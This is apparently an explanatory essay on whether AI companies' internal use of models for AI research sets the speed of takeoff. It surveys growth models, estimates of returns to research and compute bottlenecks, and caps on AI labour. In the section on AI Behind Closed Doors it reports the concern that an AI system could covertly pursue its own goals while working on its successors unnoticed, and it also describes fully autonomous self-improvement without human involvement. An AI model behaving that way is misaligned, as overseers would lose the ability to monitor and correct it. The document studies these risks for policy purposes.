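# Internal use of AI for AI research as the driver of takeoff speed

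## The claim that internal use sets the pace

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. Researchers at the leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, delegate coding, test runs and data preparation to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. This produces a more capable model, which then helps with the same work. This cycle is usually called recursive self-improvement. If each round came faster than the last, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

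Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. One view is that its speed depends mainly on how a company uses a model for its own research, and much less on when the public gets the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), attributed a drastic speed-up since that summer primarily to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

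This claim matters a good deal for policy. If it is right, a government could slow a takeoff by restricting only the use of new models for AI research, leaving companies free to train and sell models. If it is wrong, the restriction would delay a takeoff only slightly, despite the great effort needed to enforce it.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Developers track this stage by the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, and points out that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement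 learning. In that stage, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This is how it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Developers often refer to reinforcement learning and other refinements together as post-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* singles out reasoning training, a kind of post-training that enables a model to think for longer about a problem.

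Researchers run many small trials before these large runs, because nobody knows in advance which mixture of data or change to the network will work at full scale. These trials use compute, meaning processing time on specialised chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. AI agents have to wait for chips to test their ideas, just as human researchers do.

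*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides the human work in AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get compute. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, and collect or generate data. In practice, the two jobs overlap.

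AI first helped mostly with engineering. Besides writing code, models now filter training data and grade answers at a scale no human staff could manage. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a future model would train. By June 2026, AI was also helping with experiments. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but still fell well short of them in choosing goals. In one case the essay describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours it traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag, work that would normally take two to three days. Anthropic chose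 that example, and it is surely a flattering one, but it shows the kind of labour at issue, most of which doesn't require brilliant ideas.

### Four uses of a model

The claim about takeoff concerns a developer's use of a model for AI research, in which the model does the work of an engineer or scientist on the next model. The developer can also run the model on other internal work, such as drafting contracts or repairing the billing system, or sell access to customers. Finally, it can train the model further, which consumes compute but produces a better model.

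Company accounts do not always separate these uses. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical breakdown of a company's compute: 64% goes to research to make models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and the rest to safeguards, other research and idle chips. Training has no separate entry, so the 64% would include training runs and test runs as well as the agents working as researchers. Research can also be hard to separate from product work, since an agent that improves a coding product may improve the next model too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept an imperfect boundary and prefer to overcount capabilities work rather than undercount it.

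The argument depends more on the order in which the uses begin than on their size. For example, a hypothetical company has a model called Heron, whose successor will be Osprey.

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Starts pretraining Heron |
| 15 March | Ends pretraining and starts reinforcement learning |
| 3 May | Gives its researchers an early version; Heron agents begin running experiments for Osprey |
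| 14 June | Gives Heron to its lawyers, accountants and support staff |
| 1 September | Puts Heron on sale |
| 4 October | Starts pretraining Osprey, using methods that Heron helped to find |

By the day it goes on sale, Heron has already been used for AI research for 121 days. Customers have had it for 33 days when Osprey's training starts. If the company had cancelled the sale, Osprey's training could still have started on the same date, with much the same methods.

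Companies have had models available internally for this long before release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found from public evidence that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and a speech model, Voice Engine, for more than a year. They also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These cases show little beyond the delay itself. OpenAI used the Voice Engine prototype for safety research and to plan its safeguards, and the chatbots of 2022 could not have run an experiment on their own. Toner and colleagues, whose participants included staff of frontier companies, provide better evidence that companies use the delay for AI research. They report that researchers at these companies often begin using new models in their work before the public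 can. Anthropic likewise charts its staff's coding sessions with a model called Mythos Preview, and lists an "internal access" version separately from the later one.

Internal use continues after sales begin. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, which suits their concern with hidden systems. Exclusivity does not matter for the speed of research, since the company's researchers keep using Heron in September as they did in August.

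### From Good to *AI Behind Closed Doors*

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is much older than today's AI companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He based this argument only on the machine's ability, without considering chip supply, the wait to run experiments or a company's decision about whether to sell its AI. Good also thought that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he spent part of the paper on a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning. Developers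 have since made a lot of progress by pretraining on text instead, but his argument about machine design does not depend on how the first such machine is built.

Good's argument is weakest in its claim to be "unquestionably" true. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the idea as a problem about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The gains could be large enough to keep the process accelerating, or they could shrink with each round until it stops. Specialists remain divided. Toner and colleagues describe some who see the early stages of Good's loop in today's research practice, and others who see something closer to the switch from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programming easier without causing an intelligence explosion.

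*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which the safety organisation Apollo Research published in April 2025, placed the loop inside AI companies. Stix and colleagues argued that these companies would first use their most advanced systems internally, and gave two reasons why they might never release some of them. The first is economic. AI researchers are a frontier company's scarcest and most valuable labour, and a company that could automate them might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Revenue from selling access could look small by comparison. The second reason is secrecy. In a race where the winner may take the whole market, a company gains by keeping its best system out of competitors' hands. Stix and colleagues pointed to Safe Superintelligence, whose declared plan is to make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and which would therefore presumably keep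 every earlier system to itself.

They worried about oversight. A system that covertly pursued its own goals could work on its successors unnoticed, and a company could gather great power before outsiders knew anything had changed. They acknowledged that the public evidence was thin, and their forecast rests largely on incentives. But developers also have an incentive to serve customers, because chips cost money and most developers get much of their money from customers.

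### The spectrum of self-improvement

Internal uses of AI for AI research differ greatly in importance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) complains that people treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as something a company either does or does not do, when it is a broad range of activities. At the mild end, companies have for years used models to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor by itself, the successor builds the next, and no human intervenes in or understands the process. Amodei says that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and thinks any company would be unwise to try.

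Current practice lies between the two. An agent that codes and runs an experiment a researcher has specified is some way along. Anthropic describes a project that is further along, in which agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety after humans had chosen the problem and the scoring. An agent that also picked the problems, with people only approving its choices, would be further still.

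How much internal use matters depends on where it falls along this range. At the mild end, it saves staff some hours, and a ban would be a nuisance. At the far end, humans do hardly any of the research, so taking the models away would stop most of the work. Amodei wants a legal threshold somewhere in between, and suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the idea but thinks the period is too short.

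### The argument and its two forms

Set out in steps, the case for the claim runs as follows.

1. The speed of AI research depends on the quantity and quality of the research labour that goes into it.
2. AI models supply such labour, and more capable models supply more of it.
3. A developer's best model works on research inside the company before outsiders can use it.
4. So AI progress feeds on itself through internal use, and the extent of that use sets how fast it can do so.

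The first three steps are empirical, and evidence could overturn any of them. The link between labour and speed is the most exposed. If experiments are waiting for chips, a million more researchers will mostly lengthen the queue. Anthropic raises a version of the problem under the name of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes that speed up only in part. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *k* times faster, and the tasks have to follow one another, the whole goes faster by a factor of

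1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only 5 times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before. At Anthropic, human code review has been part of the work that didn't speed up, and it became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. The same essay says that large-scale research progress is mostly a function of tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. This is in tension with the idea that labour sets the pace.

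It is now hard to dispute that models supply research labour, but it is less clear how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI development at the company was going about twice as fast as a year earlier, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This step in the argument could still fail if agents wrote a lot of code that made little difference to the next model.

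The head start inside the company could shrink. If competition forced every developer to sell a model within a week of staff first using it, early access would give internal use almost no advantage. The claim would then have to depend on other things that outsiders lack, such as the company's code, unpublished methods and chips.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if whatever the outside world contributes to research is small or slow. People who make the claim differ, often without saying so, in how much of this they assume. The strong form of the claim is that release is irrelevant, so a developer that never sold anything would advance just as fast. The weak form is that release matters, but slowly and indirectly, through the money that buys chips, data from customers, and research that outsiders do with the models they rent.

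The strong form is hard to defend as a general rule, because a model on sale can do AI research for whoever pays. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that an auditor enforcing a delay on internal use would have to check that the company's publicly sold models were not doing AI research whose results then returned to the company, and that the company was not renting a competitor's model to do that research. Over a few months, though, the strong form may be close to true. If Heron's maker cancels the September sale, Osprey's training in October hardly changes. But if it sells nothing for two years, it may be unable to pay for the chips needed to train the model after Osprey.

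## Growth models: research speed as a function of the AI labour share

If internal use of AI sets the pace of a takeoff, the effect of limiting that use depends on how strongly research speed responds to research labour. Economists model this relationship with a standard equation, which several groups have adapted to AI companies. One of its terms is the AI labour share, the fraction of a developer's compute used to run AI models that do AI research. The equation can therefore give a first estimate of how limiting that share would affect research speed.

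### The law of motion

Let *A* be the level of a company's AI software, which covers algorithms, training data and everything else except the chips. It is easiest to measure by efficiency, so *A* doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally able model. Let *C* be the company's compute, which stays fixed for now, and *s* the AI labour share. The company's AI research labour is then *s* × *C* × *A*. For example, a company with a share of 64% and 100,000 chips, each able to run one AI researcher, has 64,000 AI researchers. After *A* doubles, it has 128,000 on the same chips.

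The link from labour to progress comes from a growth theory that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how to adapt it to AI. Software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *L* is research labour and θ is a constant for how productive a researcher is. λ measures the returns to more labour. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, so with λ = 0.5, four times as many of them produce only twice the progress. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The larger it is, the more labour each further doubling of *A* takes. Putting *sCA* in place of *L* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

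growth rate of *A* = θ × (*sC*)^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

Software appears here with the exponent λ − β because improving it adds researchers, which speeds up progress through λ, but also uses up the easier ideas, which slows progress through β. If λ is greater than β, growth gets faster as *A* rises. If the two are equal, growth is exponential at a steady rate, and if λ is smaller, growth fades. Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research effort.

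In that case the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Each small gain in *A* takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed of progress at that level. Adding up these times, from today's level *A*₀ to infinity, gives the time to blow-up:

*T* = 1 / ((λ − β) × θ × (*sC*)^λ × *A*₀^(λ − β))

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which AI has taken over all AI research. It takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from estimates of past research and assumes the first doubling of *A* takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), *A* becomes infinite at 19 months with the same inputs.

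Nobody in this literature expects infinite progress. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, however short, there is no date at which progress becomes infinite, although growth can still be much faster than exponential. *T* is more useful as a measure of how quickly a company would pass through the phase in which the equation roughly holds.

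### What a smaller share does

The share *s* enters *T* only through (*sC*)^λ, so cutting *s* to a quarter multiplies *T* by 4^λ. A smaller share therefore lengthens the timetable by a constant factor but does not change whether progress accelerates, which depends on how λ compares with β. Li and colleagues get the same result for a company that diverts a fixed part of its AI workforce to other work, such as safety.

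Suppose λ is 0.5 and a company with a share of 64% is 18 months from blow-up. If a rule cuts the share to 16%, the remaining time doubles to 36 months, since 4^0.5 = 2. A cut from 8% to 2% would also double the remaining time, because the multiplier depends only on the ratio between the old and new shares. A later cut adds less time because there is less left to multiply. If the rule took effect a year later, with six months left, it would add six months instead of 18.

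The process is also unlikely to take exactly eighteen months. Li and colleagues model improvements as arriving at random, using the λ and β from Chan's calculation. When each improvement doubles *A*, the average time to blow-up is 19 months, but one run in twenty takes less than 9.7 months and one in twenty takes more than 31.9. The spread is far narrower with many small improvements.

The formula multiplies the AI labour share, *s*, by compute, *C*, so a company can make up for a smaller *s* with a larger *C*. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A company whose compute grew at that rate would replace the lost AI labour after about 14 months, though without the rule it would have four times as much AI labour by then.

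The doubling in the example depends on λ = 0.5. With λ = 1, the same cut turns 18 months into six years, and with the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, into more than ten. A λ above 1 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles progress, whereas λ is usually included because extra researchers get in each other's way. The 1.40 may partly reflect the growth of compute over the same years. But even between 0.5 and 1 the difference is large. Most of the effort in this field has gone into estimating the ratio *r*, which determines whether progress accelerates, but the slowdown from a given limit depends on λ by itself, which is harder to isolate from historical growth rates.

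Li and colleagues consider a limit that tightens as AI improves, with the share falling in proportion to *A*^(−γ), where γ sets how quickly it falls. AI labour then grows only as fast as *A*^(1 − γ), and progress accelerates only if λ(1 − γ) is greater than β. With Chan's values, a γ of 0.279 is just enough to hold growth to a steady exponential, and a higher γ would slow it. At 0.279, a company that started at 64% would be down to about 34% when its software had become ten times better, and to 9% when it had become a thousand times better. In the model, a tightening limit can therefore end an explosion that a fixed cap only delays, but applying it would require measuring *A*, and there is no agreed way to do that.

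### When human researchers set the pace

The basic equation omits human researchers. If human and AI researchers could do each other's jobs, total labour would be *H* + *sCA*, where *H* is the human staff. While AI labour is only a tenth of human labour, cutting it to a quarter of its original amount removes less than 7% of the total, and research barely slows. Human staff also restrict how much any limit can slow research, because even with *s* at zero, the company can still work at the speed its staff can manage alone.

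The assumption of interchangeable researchers is too generous to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under the usual equation some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His alternative treats research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a fraction α and people can do all. The tasks need one another, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far more work on one can make up for less on another. However much AI labour the company has, its research effort cannot exceed

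*H* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 80% of the tasks and σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the ceiling is 62 times what the human staff could do alone. If σ is zero, meaning no task can make up for another, the ceiling is 5 times, as under Amdahl's law.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a company in the first of these positions that cuts its AI labour share to a quarter. AI labour and research effort are in multiples of the human staff, and the last column assumes λ = 0.5.

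| AI labour, before and after | Research effort before | Research effort after | Fall in speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.025 | 1.1 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 4 → 1 | 5 | 2 | 37% |
| 100 → 25 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 26% |
| 10,000 → 2,500 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 3% |

The basic equation would give a fall of 50% in every row. Here, cutting AI labour to a quarter has little effect at either end of the table. At the low end, AI does too little for the cut to matter. Once AI labour is 10,000 times the human staff, research speed is limited by how fast people do the remaining 20% of tasks, and a quarter of the AI labour is still more than enough for the rest.

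The bottom row may be plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. A cap on the share could therefore come too late to have much effect if AI labour became that cheap while some necessary work still needed people. However, the table holds the 80% fixed, while better AI would also take over more of the tasks.

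### Forethought's software intelligence explosion

The most influential analysis of returns to research effort comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) start from the moment when AI can do every task in AI research. They hold compute fixed and ask whether software progress alone could then keep accelerating, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

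They illustrate the question with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it needs 1.5 months, and each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. The number of researchers then becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

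If a company may use only a quarter of the hardware, it writes papers at a quarter of the speed, so the eight months become 32 (the toy model has no duplicated work, so λ = 1). In the case where progress fizzles out, it still does so, but takes four times as long.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. They can therefore estimate *r* before AI does the research, by comparing the growth of software with the growth in human research effort. They judge that the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months, probably faster than the research behind it has grown. That would put *r* above 1, and they give a range of 1 to 4.

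Other estimates overlap with Forethought's but are mostly lower. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated returns in three fields of AI and found ranges that run from below 1 to above 1. Forethought itself used a central value of 1.2 in a later paper.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
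| Forethought's later paper | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An earlier estimate for computer chess programs came out at 0.83, which would mean a fizzle.

The pace of progress depends heavily on *r*. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. If *r* is 3, the following doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41 days, 55 days, 74 days and 100 days. Even with this slowdown, software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to today's annual progress from software and hardware together. A limit on the AI labour share could therefore be useful even if *r* is below 1,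 since it would spread that initial progress over a longer time.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. The researchers describe their model as "extremely basic" and put little faith in the specific numbers.

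### A condition for today's partly automated research

Forethought's condition applies after AI has taken over all of AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what it would take for progress to sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the work. They follow the loop from better algorithms to more capable models, then to more research effort, and back to better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

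(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them can hold back the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and put the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5. The remaining term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

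Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the Claude model of February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. By this calculation, the loop was not yet self-sustaining. However, an average over the whole period is a poor guide to the latest models, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. Their calibration also predates METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic was going twice as fast as a year earlier.

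Their analysis also expresses the middle term as the fraction of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of it. They put that number at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on AI labour to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 it would have to spend all of it.

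A cap on the AI labour share would not necessarily keep the loop below the threshold, because the link to spending holds only while the company can choose the cheapest mix of people, experiments and AI labour. When a law makes AI labour scarce, each additional unit can become more valuable. In the third row of the earlier table, a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by 0.34% before the cut and by 0.55% after it. Research is slower under the cap but responds more strongly to each improvement in AI, so the loop can still accelerate.

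A regulator also could not say at present how far a particular cap would reduce AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but the size of that share cannot be worked out from its growth rate alone.

### Cheaper AI labour and fewer human-only tasks

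Tadepalli splits AI progress into efficiency and capability, and in his model an explosion needs both. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already do. Capability gains shrink the set of tasks that only people can do.

If only efficiency improves, the company has far more AI labour than it can use until people finish the human-only tasks. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research effort, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower of the two.

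Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth of AI efficiency by the growth of research staff, and gets 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's test set that each time the length AI can complete doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold. The calculation assumes that the 96 test tasks have the same spread of lengths as real AI research, which nobody outside the companies can check.

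Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Most of the uncertainty that a single better measurement could remove comes from the speed of efficiency progress. The estimates he uses for that speed range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

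Neither condition includes the AI labour share, so a fixed limit on it again delays an explosion without preventing it. In the long run, the size of the delay depends on whether efficiency or capability improves more slowly. If efficiency does, research effort eventually becomes proportional to the compute that runs AI researchers, and cutting the share slows research by as much as in the basic equation. If capability does, research effort eventually becomes proportional to the number of human researchers, and the share hardly matters. Tadepalli's estimates favour the first case, in which the bottom row of the table would apply only temporarily.

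Tadepalli himself suggests slowing efficiency gains. At his central estimate, lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model, however fast capability improved. That margin is very small compared with the plausible range for those returns, which runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A cap on efficiency would also cover a model that writes better code at the same cost, because Tadepalli counts better work on a task that AI can already do as efficiency.

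### Parameters from human-driven research

Every number in these models comes from a period when people did most of the research and compute was growing quickly. Neither condition would hold in a takeoff driven by AI labour on a fixed stock of chips.

Ho and Whitfill measure a field's research labour by counting the authors who published in it, which treats a student's first paper and a senior researcher's tenth as the same input. Chan and colleagues list further reasons to doubt the estimates. Some of the progress that these studies credit to software may have come from, or depended on, growing compute, in which case *r* would be lower once compute stopped growing. Most studies also leave out post-training, and including it could raise *r*. Economists have tested the equation on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so applying it to millions of AI researchers is a long extrapolation.

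The value of λ is especially uncertain for AI. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get in each other's way less than people do, since they can share databases and copy themselves after agreeing on a plan. λ would then be higher than for human teams, and cutting the AI labour share would gain more time. If research also needs a lot of experiment compute that labour cannot replace, each additional AI researcher contributes less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that in that case software progress alone could not produce an explosion unless it could do so with a constant human staff.

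The basic equation also counts researchers without adjusting for their ability. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because *A* measures how many copies the chips can run, not how intelligent they are. A cap on the share limits the number of copies, but a company could still use its best model for the few decisions that matter most, such as which large training run to start. One excellent choice there may be worth more than thousands of routine experiments, in which case the formula overstates what the cap would achieve.

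Companies could reduce some of this uncertainty fairly cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. Companies could spend even less by asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers and the same compute, or with twice the compute and the same researchers.

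## Estimates of whether compute is the real bottleneck

The growth models above mostly leave out the compute needed for experiments. If experiments are already delayed by a shortage of chips, adding AI researchers would speed up research only a little, and a rule that removed many of them would slow it only a little. This objection counts against both a fast takeoff and the idea of slowing one by limiting internal use.

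How much a shortage of compute slows AI research depends on whether labour can replace experiments. A researcher who thinks for another week may work out on paper what a test run would have shown. If that often works, a company with few chips and a lot of AI labour can still make fast progress.

### A formula with two inputs

Economists describe this trade-off with a constant-elasticity formula. With research labour *L*, experiment compute *E* and equal weights on the two, it is

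research output = (½ × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × *E*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily labour replaces experiment compute, whereas Tadepalli's σ measured how easily one research task replaces another. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, so enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if σ is below 1, so the scarcer input caps output. The law of motion then uses output in place of labour, so with λ = 0.5 a 75% fall in output halves the speed of progress.

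A company with plenty of AI labour might have *L* = 16 and *E* = 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2*LE*/(*L* + *E*), which gives an output of 1.88. Cutting labour to a quarter lowers output to 1.6, a fall of 15%. If σ is 2, the same cut lowers output from 6.25 to 2.25, a fall of 64%.

Suppose that *L* and *E* are both 1. With σ = 0.5, cutting labour to a quarter lowers output from 1 to 0.4, or by 60%. The company would lose only 44% with σ = 2. The loss is larger with σ = 0.5 because labour is no longer in surplus and spare chips cannot replace it. A compute bottleneck therefore means that a loose limit on labour has little effect, but a tight one still lowers output. Even the company that started with *L* = 16 would lose 79% of its output if a rule cut its labour to 0.25.

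It is also unclear whether a company would ever hold such a surplus. AI researchers run on chips too, and a company with too many of them could move some of those chips to experiments without waiting for a rule. A large surplus makes sense only if AI labour needs so few chips that moving them would add little to the experiments. OpenAI increased the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents a hundredfold, which suggests that it still had uses for them in mid-2026, though that share may have started near zero.

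### What companies' spending implies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, gives the main direct estimate of σ for AI companies, inferred from what four of them bought. σ is how strongly a company increases its chips per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages. The increase should be large if chips can replace researchers, and zero if the company needs the two in fixed proportions. The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. (Those ranges add up to 25 company-years, although the main regressions list 27 observations.)

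With ordinary compute as the second input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute used in its training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more frontier experiments.

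The answer flips because fixed-size experiments got cheaper while frontier-sized ones got more expensive. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while training runs become a hundred times larger. A fixed-size experiment then costs a tenth as much, but one that grows with the training runs costs ten times as much. Meanwhile, the company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. If fixed-size experiments are what matter, the company is shifting its spending toward an input that got cheaper, as it would if chips could replace researchers. But if research depends on frontier-sized experiments, the company is spending a larger share on them even as they get more expensive, which suggests that it cannot do without them.

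The near-zero estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check. The estimate with ordinary compute is less robust. It drops to 1.49 for the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make the inputs mild complements rather than substitutes.

The data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An error of the same factor every year would not change the estimate of σ, but an error that grew or shrank over the decade would.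 Fixing the ratio also fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the data contain no variation in the input whose importance is in question. Whitfill and Wu concede that this estimate could be "badly wrong" for that reason.

Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive in their September 2026 review and say it is still unclear whether larger training runs require more experiment compute. They list no newer estimate. Tadepalli, whose model dates from October, mentions experiment compute as a possible bottleneck and leaves it to future research.

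In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill chose a middle value for σ, 1. At that value, how strongly output responds to each input depends on the input's share of research spending. They guess that companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. Cutting labour to a quarter would then lower output by 37%, and the same cut to experiment compute would lower it by 60%. With compute fixed, the returns to research effort, *r*, shrink to a third, which takes their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the 1 that accelerating progress requires.

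### A forecast in which only compute matters

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete with 50% reliability, on the assumption that compute alone drives AI progress. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's compute also grew exponentially.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency follows the law of motion, with experiment compute in place of labour. If compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Both factors therefore depend on compute growth, so halving that growth halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's own projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI reaches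 month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend had continued.

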